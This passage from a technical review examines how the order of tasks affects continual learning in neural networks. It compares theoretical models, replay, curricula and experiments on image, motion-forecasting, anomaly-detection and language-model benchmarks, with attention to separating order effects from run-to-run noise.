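Tsipory and colleagues give another explanation for the two studies that they say trained a separate model for each task. Using separate models prevents forgetting, so only transfer between tasks matters.

Placing similar tasks next to each other is the natural choice when a learner can transfer knowledge only from the task immediately before the current one, because a dissimilar task provides little useful knowledge and the learner can't draw on older tasks instead. *Curriculum Learning of Multiple Tasks* (Pentina, Sharmanska and Lampert, 2014) studies such a learner and lists this restriction as a limitation. The paper derives an error bound that depends on the order of the tasks, and an algorithm that uses the bound to choose an order. Because of the restriction, the algorithm produces one or more sequences of related tasks. On two datasets, learning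 in sequence could beat learning all the tasks jointly.

The explanation does not fit the other study. In *Sequence Transferability and Task Order Selection in Continual Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) train a single network on the whole sequence with replay, which mixes stored images from earlier tasks into the training on each new task. They then measure the final network's accuracy on every task. They train separate models only to estimate how well each task transfers to the others, which they use to plan the order.

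Part of their work seems to support learning similar tasks close together, since a network should adapt most easily to tasks like those it has just learned. For each sequence, they estimated how easily the network could adapt to each new task just before learning it, and averaged the estimates. This average correlated positively with final accuracy in all 48 combinations of dataset, replay method and memory size, with coefficients between 0.36 and 0.93, although not all were statistically significant. But some sequences may contain easier tasks, which would raise both the average and the final accuracy. The estimate also reflects everything the network has learned so far, not only the previous task.

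At each step, their ordering method picks the task that transfers worst to all the remaining ones, on the grounds that starting with hard tasks tends to help later learning. It does not deliberately put similar tasks together. The method resembles Li and Hiratani's rule of learning the least typical tasks first, except that it totals each task's transfer only over the tasks still to come.

The rule can place either similar or dissimilar tasks next to each other. If we use similarity as a proxy for transfer and apply the rule to the table of distances between tasks A to D in the previous section, it would start with D, the least typical task, and then pick C, the task most similar to D. On Split CIFAR-100, the method beat random orders both when it ordered 20 tasks at once and when the tasks came in four successive batches of five. It still beat them when the planning models saw only one image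 per class. Nguyen and colleagues did not test an order that deliberately maximised similarity between neighbours, so their study is not evidence for such an order.

### How the models' assumptions lead to different orders

Much of the remaining disagreement follows from what each model allows to differ between tasks and from what its researchers measure.

| Model | What differs between tasks | Jointly solvable? | Measure | Neighbours that do better |
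|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Targets; the inputs have the same distribution | No, unless the tasks have the same ideal weights | Forgetting and final error | Dissimilar for forgetting in the cases they prove; neighbours do not affect final error |
| Evron and colleagues (2022) | Inputs | Yes, by assumption | Forgetting | No general rule; similar neighbours can forget almost everything |
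| Li and Hiratani | Inputs and outputs | Yes, in general | Final error | Dissimilar when outputs agree and inputs are similar enough on average; similar inputs together in the example with unrelated outputs |
| Tsipory and colleagues | Inputs, without restriction | Yes, by assumption | Average error at the end | Dissimilar, though a single greedy pass can fail; often similar for regret |
| Hiratani | Inputs and outputs of two tasks | Yes, in general | Transfer and retention | None, since swapping the two tasks changes nothing |
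| Cao and colleagues | Optimal weights | Not required | Upper bound on forgetting | Similar tasks far apart if q < 1; similar tasks early and close together if q or ρ > 1 |
| Pentina and colleagues | Each task has its own weights | Not required | Accuracy on each task | Similar |

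## How much order matters beside the first task, task size and chance

The image experiments in earlier sections used about the same amount of data for every task in a set. In the motion-forecasting study by Li and colleagues, one task was far smaller than the others. They also ran each order three times to compare the effect of order with the variation between runs of the same order.

### Four road layouts in all 24 orders

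The network uses a map and the recent movements of a road user and its neighbours to predict several possible end points for that road user. Its error is the distance in metres from the true end point to the closest prediction. Each task covers one type of road layout. Li and colleagues measured the distance between two tasks as the area between their cumulative speed distributions, in metres per second (m/s).

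| Task | Recorded trajectories | Total distance to the other three tasks (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| A, urban merge | 5,378 | 8.00 |
| B, highway merge | 50,905 | 7.14 |
| C, intersection | 134,269 | 5.73 |
| D, roundabout | 103,540 | 5.63 |

Task A is 10 to 25 times smaller than the others and the least typical. Li and colleagues compared plain sequential training with three algorithms that keep 2,000 old records in memory: DER (dark experience replay), SyReM (synergetic memory rehearsal) and GSM (gradient scenario memory).

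For each score, they added up the squared deviations of all 288 runs from the overall mean. They split this total into parts due to the order, the algorithm, the interaction between the two (algorithms responding differently to the same order), and the remaining differences between runs with the same order and algorithm. They then divided the order's part into the identity of the first task and everything else about the order. The table gives each part as a percentage of the total. The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the closest prediction is too far off.

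| Score | First task | Rest of the order | Algorithm | Interaction | Run to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just-learned error, distance | 69.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 11.3 | 16.0 |
| Just-learned error, miss rate | 58.3 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 10.3 | 23.4 |
| Backward transfer, distance | 75.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| Backward transfer, miss rate | 89.8 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| Just-learned error without the first task, distance | 4.9 | 20.7 | 2.3 | 20.2 | 52.0 |

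In the first four rows, order accounts for 65% to 91% of the variation, and 90% to 99% of that comes from the choice of first task. In the last row, which leaves out the error on the first task, order accounts for about 26% of the variation and run-to-run differences for 52%.

Order still has some effect after the first task. Under Li and colleagues' formula, run-to-run noise alone would make order appear to account for about 6% of the total. About half of the remaining order effect comes from the position of task A. The interaction's 20.2% is close to the 19% that noise would produce.

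### Why the smallest task dominates

When the network learned A first, its error on A just afterwards averaged 21.5 m, with individual runs ranging from 4.7 to 42.9 m. When it learned any other task first, the average error on that task was 1.0 to 2.8 m. The error on A just after learning it was 3.30 m when A came second, 1.87 m when it came third and 1.18 m when it came last. By the end of training, the error on A was between 0.96 and 1.18 m whatever its position, so training on the later tasks corrected the large error from learning A first.

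Li and colleagues say that A's small size, its unusual speeds or both could explain the failure. A's distance from the other tasks can hardly be the direct cause, because the network has not seen those tasks yet, so the cause must lie in A itself. The shortage of data is the obvious candidate, although A's road users also have the highest median speed.

The study averages backward transfer over all stages of training, so the first task enters the formula most often. With four tasks, the first task's error, measured right after training on it, gets a weight of 11/18, compared with 5/18 for the second task and 2/18 for the third. A first-task error of 21.5 m therefore adds about 13.2 m to the starting level from which the formula measures improvement. Negative backward transfer means improvement.

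| First task | Error on it just after learning (m) | Mean just-learned error (m) | Backward transfer (m) | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.52 | 6.25 | −12.23 | 1.28 |
| B | 2.77 | 1.81 | −0.12 | 1.52 |
| C | 1.04 | 1.12 | +0.52 | 1.50 |
| D | 1.32 | 1.45 | +0.54 | 1.48 |

The final models differ by only about 0.2 m, even though starting with A looks more than 12 m better than starting with any other task when judged by backward transfer alone. This is an extreme example of the identity that links forgetting to just-learned error.

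The same distortion affects comparisons between algorithms. GSM had the best average backward transfer, but only because of the six orders that start with A. Two of those orders, A, B, C, D and A, B, D, C, give exactly opposite rankings of the four algorithms by just-learned error. These rankings depend mainly on how well each algorithm happened to learn A, even though that stage is the same in both orders.

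Final error separates the methods more clearly than just-learned error. SyReM's final error averaged 1.08 m, against 1.43 m for GSM and 1.63 m for both DER and plain training. Li and colleagues counted a lead as real if it exceeded the typical spread of repeated runs. By that standard, one method led on final error in 17 of the 24 orders, but on just-learned error in only 4.

### What this means for starting with the atypical task

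If speed distance defines similarity, the rule of learning the least typical task first gives the order A, B, C, D. Averaged over the algorithms, that order had the highest mean just-learned error of all 24 orders, at 6.92 m, compared with 1.11 m for the reverse order. All six orders that start with A did badly, and it is probably chance that A, B, C, D did worst among them.

Starting with A did, however, give a lower final error of 1.28 m, about 15% less than the average of the other starts. This fits both the final-error rule of Lin and colleagues and Li and Hiratani's advice, although Li and colleagues did not test the difference against run-to-run variation. Orders that start with A also never end with it, and in the linear models the end is by far the worst place for an odd task.

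The advice therefore depends on when people use the model. Starting with the small, atypical task did not make the final model worse here, but a car fleet that used the forecaster after its first training stage would have had predictions that were off by about 20 m. The linear theories cannot predict this error, because their models fit every task perfectly, however little data it has.

Path length explained little of the difference in just-learned error between orders. By speed distance, the shortest path through the four tasks is A, D, C, B or its reverse, but the mean just-learned error was 6.13 m in the first direction and 1.33 m in the reverse. Li and colleagues also compared the longest and shortest paths that begin with the same task. When the paths began with B, C or D, the longest had the higher just-learned error, but it also placed A earlier.

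They searched for a better summary of an order by testing 300 combinations of distance measure and formula against the results. They kept one that describes whether the steps between tasks grow or shrink along the sequence. Its correlations with the four main scores had absolute values between 0.61 and 0.74, but it mostly reflected the position of A, which alone correlated more strongly (0.73 to 0.79). When they computed the distances from acceleration instead of speed, the correlations changed sign. So a distance measure can seem to predict the effect of order when it only singles out one difficult task.

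### Measuring how unevenly order treats the tasks

Average performance across tasks can hide a task on which the model does well in some orders and badly in others. *Scalable and Order-robust Continual Learning with Additive Parameter Decomposition* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2019) treats this as a question of fairness and gives disease diagnosis as an example. It uses a measure called order-normalised performance disparity (OPD), which is the difference between the best and worst final performance on a task when the model is trained in several random orders. If accuracy on a task is 60%, 64% and 71% in three orders, its OPD is 11 points. The average and maximum OPD summarise the results for all tasks.

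They split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and used five random orders. The table gives some of their results, with accuracy in percent and OPD in percentage points.

| Method | Mean accuracy | Average OPD | Maximum OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate network for each task | 63.75 | 0.98 | 2.23 |
| Penalty for moving away from the previous weights | 48.73 | 8.62 | 17.77 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 53.72 | 7.06 | 15.37 |
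| Network that grows with each task (RCL) | 55.26 | 5.90 | 11.50 |
| Additive parameter decomposition | 60.74 | 1.79 | 3.43 |

Task order cannot affect separate networks, so their OPD of about one point in the first row must come from run-to-run variation. The other scores should be compared with that level rather than with zero.

OPD also depends on the number of orders, because adding orders can widen the gap between the best and worst results but never narrow it. If the differences between orders are normally distributed noise, the expected gap is about 2.3 standard deviations for five orders and 3.1 for ten. OPD scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of orders. *Order-Robust Class Incremental Learning* (2025) applies OPD to random class orders.

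### Methods that make order matter less

Yoon and colleagues' own method, additive parameter decomposition, builds each task's weights by applying a task-specific mask to a set of shared weights and adding a small correction with few nonzero entries. When a new task changes the shared weights, the method adjusts the old tasks' corrections to keep each old task's weights close to what they were. For the ten CIFAR-100 tasks, it needed about a third more storage than the original network. The model must be told which task an input belongs to so that it can use the right mask and correction.

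Preventing forgetting does not remove the effect of order. Yoon and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers, then CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100, and in the reverse order. Piggyback, one of the methods they tested, keeps the weights from the first task fixed and learns only a mask for each later one, so it forgets nothing. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 41% when house numbers came first and 67% when CIFAR-100 came first. Progressive networks, which also freeze what they have learned, had almost the same gap. Additive decomposition narrowed the gap, scoring 61% and 67%.

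The house numbers are the task least like the others, since both CIFAR datasets contain photographs of animals and objects. Starting with them was a poor choice for a network that must build all later learning on its first task.

*Mitigating Task-Order Sensitivity and Forgetting via Hierarchical Second-Order Consolidation* (Nag, Raghavan and Narayanan, February 2026) presents a method that reduces the effect of order in two steps. First, tasks are put into small groups, of two in the experiments. A local copy of the model learns each group in every possible order, and the method keeps the best result. Then a second, slower model moves toward the local one, but less in directions where the loss on old tasks curves steeply.

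The slower model's update minimises a quadratic approximation of the old tasks' loss plus λ/2 times the squared distance to the local model. If g is the gradient of the old loss, H its Hessian and d the difference between the local and the slow weights, the step is

(H + λI)⁻¹ × (λd − g)

The experiments use only the diagonal of H. When g is close to zero, a weight with curvature h moves λ/(λ + h) of the way to its local value. With λ = 1, a weight with curvature 9 moves 10% of the way, and one with curvature 0.1 moves 91%.

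They added this to a replay method called SER (strong experience replay) and tested it on all 120 orders of five two-class MNIST tasks. The standard deviation of final accuracy across orders fell from 5.6 to 1.8 points. Mean accuracy rose from 88.5% to 95.6%, and forgetting fell from 32.0 to 9.8 points. The standard deviation also fell from 8.4 to 5.6 points on a text dataset and from 6.8 to 4.2 on a citation network. Adding another level to the hierarchy raised the standard deviation to 4.3 points on MNIST but lowered it on CIFAR-100.

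Three things qualify these gains:

- Training took about four times as long, 121.6 seconds per order instead of 28.3.
- The method needs the data of a whole group at once. A learner that holds two tasks' data could simply train on both together, and the seven baselines do not include that option.
- Nag and colleagues fixed a single random seed. The spread of 1.8 may therefore include differences that repeated runs of one order would also show, and they do not separate the two.

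The benefit also shrank as the replay memory grew. Part of the improvement on MNIST may reflect accuracy approaching its ceiling, where task order can make less difference.

### Order checks in studies of language models

Recent papers on continual learning in language and multimodal models mostly treat task order as a robustness check, proposing a method and then rerunning it in a few other orders.

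Han, Liang and colleagues (*TRACE*, 2026) fine-tune LLaMA3-8B on mathematics, medical questions and code, updating only the weights that matter most for the current task. Across all six task orders, the average score over the three tasks ranged from 53.0 to 62.3, with a mean of 56.5 and a standard deviation of 3.8. The mathematics score ranged from 46.9 to 63.8. They conclude that the method is robust because even the worst order beat the best baseline, which scored 46.3. However, their main comparison reports the baselines in only one order, so it does not show how much the baselines' scores depend on order.

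These six results are also a rough test of ordering by dissimilarity, if we assume that mathematics and code are similar and that medical questions differ from both. Placing medicine in the middle, as the longest-path rule would, gave 58.1 and 58.9. Placing it first, as the least-typical-first rule would, gave 62.3 and 53.4, the best and second-worst results. Han and colleagues give one figure for each order, so these differences could be largely due to chance.

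Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, trained four models on eight tasks in three orders based on the setups of earlier papers. Their method, SVC, changes only selected directions in each weight matrix. The table gives the average final score over the eight tasks for each order.

| Model | Plain sequential fine-tuning | SVC |
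|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 39.2, 29.8, 20.1 | 49.6, 50.5, 49.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.8, 23.8, 13.2 | 48.4, 48.7, 44.8 |
| Gemma2-9B | 34.1, 34.8, 34.0 | 50.3, 55.0, 55.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 50.2, 46.2, 48.5 | 57.1, 56.7, 57.9 |

On Llama3-8B, plain fine-tuning varied by 19 points across task orders and SVC by little more than one. On Gemma2-9B, SVC varied more, by 5.6 points compared with 0.8 for plain fine-tuning. No order was best for plain fine-tuning on all four models, so a good order for one model may not suit another.

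Order also affected abilities that the models had before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-9B on a sequence of tasks with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, and then tested it on school mathematics problems. It solved 73% of them after the first order, 57% after the second and 4% after the third. The results table gives no run-to-run spread, but ordinary noise is unlikely to explain a gap between 73% and 4%.

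*Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tests its method on ten types of question about images, in the standard order and three random orders. The method beat an earlier one, CL-MoE, on final performance and forgetting in all four orders. *Merge before Forget* (2025) reports the average and maximum order-normalized performance disparity (OPD) for Llama-2-7B-chat on three benchmarks, and its method had the lowest disparity.

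*MedCL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical language tasks, has the most careful design of this group. It tests the T5-base model on eight random task orders and reports the standard deviation across orders and an interval for each method's mean. It compares two methods by taking the difference between their scores within each order, so an order that is hard for both does not obscure the difference between them. An exact test then calculates how often randomly flipping the signs of the eight differences would give a result at least as extreme. Eight orders allow 256 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.008. After correction for multiple comparisons, two methods scored significantly higher than replay on this test.

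None of these papers ordered the tasks by how similar they are. They show that order can change a language model's scores by several points or more, but not which orders are good.

### Telling an order effect from chance

When each order is run only once, the spread across orders combines the effect of order with run-to-run variation. If the two are independent, their variances add. In the study by Han and colleagues, the standard deviation across orders was 3.8 points. If repeated runs of a single order varied with a standard deviation of 3 points, the effect of order would have a standard deviation of √(3.8² − 3²), or about 2.3 points. If repeated runs varied by 3.8 points, the results would give no evidence that order matters.

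An experiment on task order therefore has to repeat at least some orders with different random starts and report the variation within an order separately from the variation between orders. Li and colleagues add that researchers should state which orders an average covers and, when there are too many to try them all, draw a sample in which each task comes first equally often. Other details are also necessary to interpret a difference:

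- **The size of each task and its error when learned alone.** Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a bad order is bad because of its neighbours or because it starts with a task that the model cannot learn from scratch.
- **Just-learned and final errors, with and without the first task.** Backward transfer alone would have made the orders starting with A look by far the best.
- **The distance measure, chosen before seeing the results.** With 300 candidates and only 24 orders, some measure will correlate well by luck.

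A test of the longest-path or least-typical-first rule should also compare it with the average over many random orders, not with one random order as Bell and Lawrence did. If the tasks differ in size, the experimenter can keep the same first task in every order. This removes the effect of a poor start, but the least-typical-first rule then can't be used to choose the first task, which is its most important position. Testing that rule requires tasks of equal size, or enough training on the first task that the model learns it properly.

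## Curriculum learning, interleaving and replay compared with ordering by dissimilarity

Curriculum learning, the best-known way of deliberately ordering training material, sorts by difficulty rather than dissimilarity. *Curriculum Learning* (Bengio et al., 2009) described the method. A network starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones, usually with the goal of doing well on one hard problem.

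One definition of curriculum learning gives every training example a weight between 0 and 1. The weights can only rise, the mix of examples must become more varied, and every weight must end at 1. Hard examples therefore join the easy ones without replacing them, so the network has little chance to forget the easy material. In continual learning, most of a task's data are no longer available once the model has learned the task.

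In one experiment, a network learned to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. It did best when it spent the first half of training on squares, circles and equilateral triangles, which vary less in shape.

Difficulty is a property of a single task, while dissimilarity is a property of a pair. A curriculum therefore doesn't determine how to order two equally hard tasks, and the longest-path order doesn't determine whether to start at the easy end. Curricula also usually include easy tasks to help the model learn the hard one, whereas final error counts every task equally.

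### Why easy problems can speed up a hard one

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*, analyse the benefit for smooth, strongly convex losses. Gradient descent then needs a number of steps roughly proportional to

κ × ln(starting distance / final distance)

The distances are from the current weights to the best weights. The condition number κ is the ratio of the loss's largest curvature to its smallest, and it is small for easy problems.

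Suppose the hard problem has κ = 100, and training must reduce the distance to its best weights from 1 to 0.001. That takes about 691 steps, up to a constant. An easy problem with κ = 10 takes 46 steps to reduce the distance to its best weights from 1 to 0.01. If those weights lie 0.04 from the best weights for the hard problem, training on the hard problem then starts at most 0.05 away and needs 391 more steps, for a total of 437 instead of 691.

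Yang and colleagues' formula implies that this speed-up does not require forgetting. If the easy and hard problems had the same best weights, the total would fall further, to 276 steps, and the model would forget nothing. Yang and colleagues conclude that forgetting is necessary, on the grounds that the two problems generally need different best weights for the curriculum to help. The formula also implies that a curriculum works best when the easy problem is close to the hard one, which is a reason to place similar problems next to each other.

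The best-known later test is *When Do Curricula Work?* (2021), in which Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur trained image classifiers with thousands of orderings. On standard datasets, curricula helped only marginally. Adding examples in random order to a growing training set worked as well or better, so any benefit came from growing the set, not from sorting the examples. Easy-to-hard order helped when training time was short or the labels were noisy, but hard-to-easy order did not.

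Newer curricula are often used in reinforcement learning, where a model gets no reward to learn from on hard problems it never solves. In 2026 Parashar and colleagues used difficulty ratings to schedule this kind of training for a language model, and Yang and colleagues report that this improved results on complex tasks.

### Rules for picking the next task

Some methods choose tasks as they go, and they differ in what they try to maximise.

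- **Closeness to the last task.** The sequential learner of Pentina and colleagues picks the task that it can fit well with a small change to the previous task's weights. This lowers an upper bound on the average error. It is nearly the reverse of the maximum-distance rule, which picks the task that moves the weights furthest. The learner can afford this because it keeps separate weights for each task.
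- **Coverage of future tasks.** Ruvolo and Eaton's 2013 learner stores a small library of shared components and builds each task's weights from a few of them. In one version, it next learns the task that the library represents worst, in order to do well on tasks it has not yet met. It needed up to 50% fewer tasks to reach a given performance than a learner with no control over the order.
- **Speed of learning.** In 2017 Graves and colleagues treated the choice as a bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly picks among options with unknown and changing payoffs. The payoff was learning progress, such as the drop in loss after training on a sample. This sometimes halved the time that recurrent networks needed, although drawing tasks uniformly at random was a surprisingly strong competitor.

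Selecting tasks by learning progress and by current error can lead to opposite choices. A task with random labels keeps a high error however long the model trains on it, so the maximum-residual rule would pick it early, while a progress-based scheduler would soon drop it. The scheduler can also return to a task that the network has started to forget, because training on it again brings quick progress.

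### Mathematics curricula that lose the easier levels

Yang and colleagues tested how much forgetting an easy-to-hard sequence causes when each level replaces the last. They fine-tuned three language models of three to seven billion weights on three sets of mathematics problems, each divided into four or five levels. Forgetting was the relative drop from the average accuracy just after each level to the average at the end. (The printed formula has the opposite sign to the results.)

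The drop was small, between 0.5% and 2.4%, but it occurred in all nine combinations. Averaged over the three datasets, it was largest for the smallest Qwen model. In one case, a model solved an easy problem after the first level but got it wrong after the fourth, because it applied a method for sums that had become familiar from the harder levels.

The learning rates were very low, between 1e-8 and 1.5e-7, which probably kept the forgetting small. Training on a level also did not reliably improve accuracy on that level. None of the methods compared trained on the levels in shuffled or reversed order, so the study shows that the curriculum led to some forgetting but doesn't show that the curriculum helped.

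### A skill ladder, reversed and scrambled

In *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, Lillo and Cheney (2026) varied the task order. Their agents used reinforcement learning to learn five tasks in small grid worlds: following an instruction to a place (A), picking up an object (B), unlocking a door with a key (C), moving obstacles (D) and completing a chain of subgoals (E). Each agent went through the sequence twice. The main order followed the skill progression from A to E, a second reversed it, and a third, C, A, E, B, D, jumped abruptly between skills.

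The table shows results, averaged over 20 runs, for an agent that simply kept training from one task to the next. A task counts as learned if the agent reached 90% of the best success rate achieved by agents trained only on that task.

| Order | Mean success rate | Share of tasks learned when trained | Backward transfer | Relative change on learned tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill ladder | 0.588 | 0.37 | −0.262 | −0.695 |
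| Reversed | 0.590 | 0.62 | −0.379 | −0.568 |
| Scrambled | 0.807 | 0.77 | −0.489 | −0.775 |

The skill ladder caused the smallest drop in performance, as measured by backward transfer, mainly because the agent learned so few tasks in the first place. The scrambled order gave the highest success rate, by a margin well outside the 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.1. It also let the agent reach the success threshold again after 3.8 million steps, compared with 6.6 million for the ladder. Agents that started afresh on every task scored between 0.36 and 0.37 in all three orders, so the scoring did not favour the scrambled one.

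The best order also depended on the method. Elastic weight consolidation scored 0.49 on the skill ladder, 0.42 on the scrambled sequence and 0.36 on the reversed ladder. Lillo and Cheney's method keeps an archive of varied policies for each task and tries several before starting a new task. It succeeded more often than the simple agent in every order, but its score ranged from 0.71 on the ladder to 0.93 on the scrambled sequence.

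This fits the advice to place dissimilar tasks next to each other but does not test it. Lillo and Cheney designed the orders around the skills the tasks require, not around measured distances between tasks, and the three orders also start and end with different tasks.

### Six orders from one table of test scores

*Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (Faber, Smendowski and Corizzo, 2026) directly compares ordering tasks by difficulty with ordering them by dissimilarity. Its benchmark splits records of computer network traffic into tasks, mostly by clustering, and each task has its own kind of normal traffic. A detector trains on normal records and has to flag attacks.

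They train a separate detector on each task and test it on all the others. The score is the ROC-AUC, the chance, as a percentage, that the detector ranks a random attack as more suspicious than a random normal record, so guessing gives 50. They also drop tasks that no detector can learn, tasks that detectors from several other tasks already solve, and near-duplicates. Here is an invented example with three tasks:

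| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 70 |
| B | 55 | 85 | 65 |
| C | 75 | 70 | 75 |

The diagonal measures difficulty, so an easy-to-hard curriculum is A, B, C. The average of the other entries in a task's row measures how well its detector generalises, and is 65 for A, 60 for B and 72.5 for C. Learning the least general task first gives B, A, C. This is close to Li and Hiratani's rule of learning the least typical task first, but the row average only counts transfer from a task to the others.

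The distance between two tasks is 100 minus the average of their two cross-scores, which gives 42.5 for A and B, 27.5 for A and C, and 32.5 for B and C. The smooth-drift order minimises the total distance between consecutive tasks, which gives A, C, B. The abrupt-drift order maximises it, which again gives A, B, C. These are the same as the shortest-path and longest-path orders.

Faber and colleagues built five benchmarks with 3 to 13 tasks and trained four types of detector in each order. The averages below are calculated from their results on the five benchmarks. "Gap" is the difference in performance between using a separate detector for each task and using a single detector that learns the tasks in sequence.

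| Order | Separate detectors | One detector in sequence | Gap | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 87.6 | 53.3 | 34.3 | 42.8 |
| Hard to easy | 83.5 | 59.5 | 24.0 | 28.9 |
| Least general first | 85.3 | 60.0 | 25.2 | 32.3 |
| Most general first | 85.7 | 53.2 | 32.5 | 40.2 |
| Smooth drift | 84.1 | 53.9 | 30.2 | 37.6 |
| Abrupt drift | 84.2 | 56.4 | 27.8 | 36.1 |

The scores of separate detectors vary with task order, although they should not, and are highest when the easy tasks come first. This is consistent with averaging the score over every stage of training, which counts early tasks more often. The gap corrects for this weighting.

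By that measure, easy-to-hard was the worst order and hard-to-easy the best. Easy-to-hard also caused more forgetting than its reverse in all five benchmarks. Learning the least general task first did much better than the opposite, and abrupt drift did slightly better than smooth drift. All three comparisons are consistent with the advice on dissimilar and atypical tasks.

The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, partly because the tasks differ greatly in size. In four of the five benchmarks, the last task in the easy-to-hard order was at least three times as large as the last task in the reverse order. In one of these benchmarks, the two tasks have 180,512 and 12,396 training records. With 20 passes in batches of 128, that is about 28,000 weight updates against 1,900, so the last task in the easy-to-hard order had far more opportunity to overwrite the others. On a precision-based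 score better suited to rare anomalies, the two orders performed about equally, though the easy-to-hard order still led to more forgetting in four of the five benchmarks.

The drift orders also need not be the shortest or longest path for any detector, because Faber and colleagues computed a path for each of three detector types and then merged them by averaging each task's position. A path has the same length in both directions, so one detector might give A, B, C and another C, B, A, and averaging those two orders gives every task the same position.

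### Interleaving as very fine alternation

All these studies train on one task for a long stretch before moving to the next. Interleaving mixes the tasks within each batch or switches between them every few steps, which is what an alternating order becomes as the time spent on each task before switching gets very short.

The single-weight example from the discussion of single-pass bounds shows why finer mixing helps. The best value of the weight is 1 for task A and −1 for task B. Suppose each turn moves the weight a fraction s of the way to the current task's best value. If the tasks alternate, the weight settles into a cycle, reaching s/(2 − s) after each turn on A and −s/(2 − s) after each turn on B. At either point, the squared error averaged over both tasks is 1 + (s/(2 − s))².

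| Share s per turn | Weight after a turn on A | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full training) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.11 |
| 0.01 (a single small step) | 0.005 | 1.00 |

The lowest possible error is 1, at a weight of 0. Alternating between tasks in long, fully trained blocks leaves the weight at the solution to whichever task came last, while alternating with tiny steps leaves it almost exactly at 0, the best compromise. A block of 54 steps of size 0.01 moves the weight 42% of the way to the current task's solution, and alternating such blocks leaves it at 0.26.

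If the learning rate falls to zero during training, s falls with it, and so does the effect of the last turn. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (Chen, 2026) proves an upper bound of this kind on the effect of order. The bound multiplies block length by the greatest influence any one moment of training can have on the final weights. A decaying learning rate keeps that influence low.

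Chen tested the idea on Qwen2.5-7B, with a training set that contained the same problems written under two answer conventions, both correct. The ten orders tested ranged from a full shuffle, through alternating blocks of 1 to 54 steps, to all of one convention followed by all of the other. With a decaying learning rate, the model used one of the conventions for 87% of its answers when the two conventions were fully separated in training, and for 41% to 49% under the other nine orders. With a constant learning rate, this share varied by 22 percentage points across eight of the mixed orders, compared with 4 points with the decaying rate.

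The order changed the style of the answers far more than the model's underlying ability, since accuracy summed over the two conventions varied by less than 10%. A test that accepts only one convention would have shown a large drop in accuracy. When the prompt named the convention, the order had almost no effect, much as continual learning is easier when the model knows the task. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the effects of blocking and of naming the convention recurred, but the pattern across block lengths did not meet the criterion Chen had set in advance.

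With small blocks and an ordinary decaying schedule, changing the task order can therefore do little to reduce forgetting. Greedy orders with repetition also return to old tasks, but they train fully on each one, so they are closer to the top row of the table than the bottom one.

### How much order matters once old data return

Replay usually mixes in only some of the old data, so it lies between blocked training and interleaving. In the two-weight example from the start of the report, learning task 1 and then task 2 ended at (2, 1), with an error of 1 on task 1. If the model keeps task 1's single example and fits it together with task 2, it has to end at (2, 0), the same point as in the reverse order. Replaying all the old data therefore removes the effect of order in this example, and replaying some of it should remove part of the effect.

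Faber and colleagues tested this on real data by repeating all six orders with a memory of 25,000 records, shared equally among the tasks seen so far. The gaps below are calculated as before.

| Order | One detector with replay | Gap with replay | Gap without replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 75.6 | 12.0 | 34.3 |
| Hard to easy | 71.2 | 12.4 | 24.0 |
| Least general first | 73.9 | 11.3 | 25.2 |
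| Most general first | 73.4 | 12.2 | 32.5 |
| Smooth drift | 73.1 | 11.0 | 30.2 |
| Abrupt drift | 74.2 | 10.1 | 27.8 |

The gap varied by 10 points between orders without replay, but by only 2 points with it. Even the 2-point difference may be noise, because the hard-to-easy and smooth-drift orders in the three-task benchmark are the same sequence, yet their replay scores differ by 3.7 points. The apparent lead of easy-to-hard order with replay comes from the scoring, since separate detectors show the same lead.

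Order can still matter with replay, since Nguyen and colleagues used it in the experiments where their transfer-based order beat random ones.

Replay can also fail if it covers too little of the earlier material. Yang and colleagues added 100 random problems from the previous level to each new level of their mathematics curricula, and forgetting rose in seven of the nine combinations they tested. In a separate experiment with one model and lower learning rates, they replayed samples from every earlier level instead. This cut forgetting by about a third on average, and choosing the samples by their estimated influence on the model cut it further. Overall accuracy hardly changed on two of the three datasets and rose by about one point on the third.

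### When to replay

When the amount of replay is fixed, its timing can matter more than many differences between task orders. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a schedule from research on human memory, in which reviews start close together and then spread out. It measures time by how far the weights have moved instead of by training steps. One "day" is the total distance the weights move in the first 24 steps on a new task, and replay happens after 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 days. During replay, a penalty that is stronger when the weights are changing fast keeps them close to their values from the end of the previous task.

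The method stores 2% of each task's training data. On a benchmark of 15 language tasks, a model with 0.6 billion weights finished with an average score of 8.2 after plain fine-tuning, 34.6 with stored examples simply mixed in and 42.1 with the full method. Joint training on all the tasks reached 48.2. These scores are averages over several task orders, so they do not show how much the score still depended on the order.

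To isolate the effect of replay timing, Feng and colleagues compared schedules with the same total amount of replay and the same order of the 15 tasks. The last column is calculated from the identity that relates final performance, just-learned performance and backward transfer.

| Gaps between replays | Final performance | Backward transfer | Mean just-learned performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening (1, 2, 4, 7, 15) | 42.5 | −2.8 | 45.1 |
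| Widening (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) | 42.3 | −2.6 | 44.7 |
| Widening (1, 4, 9, 16) | 41.5 | −3.2 | 44.5 |
| Equal | 40.9 | −3.6 | 44.3 |
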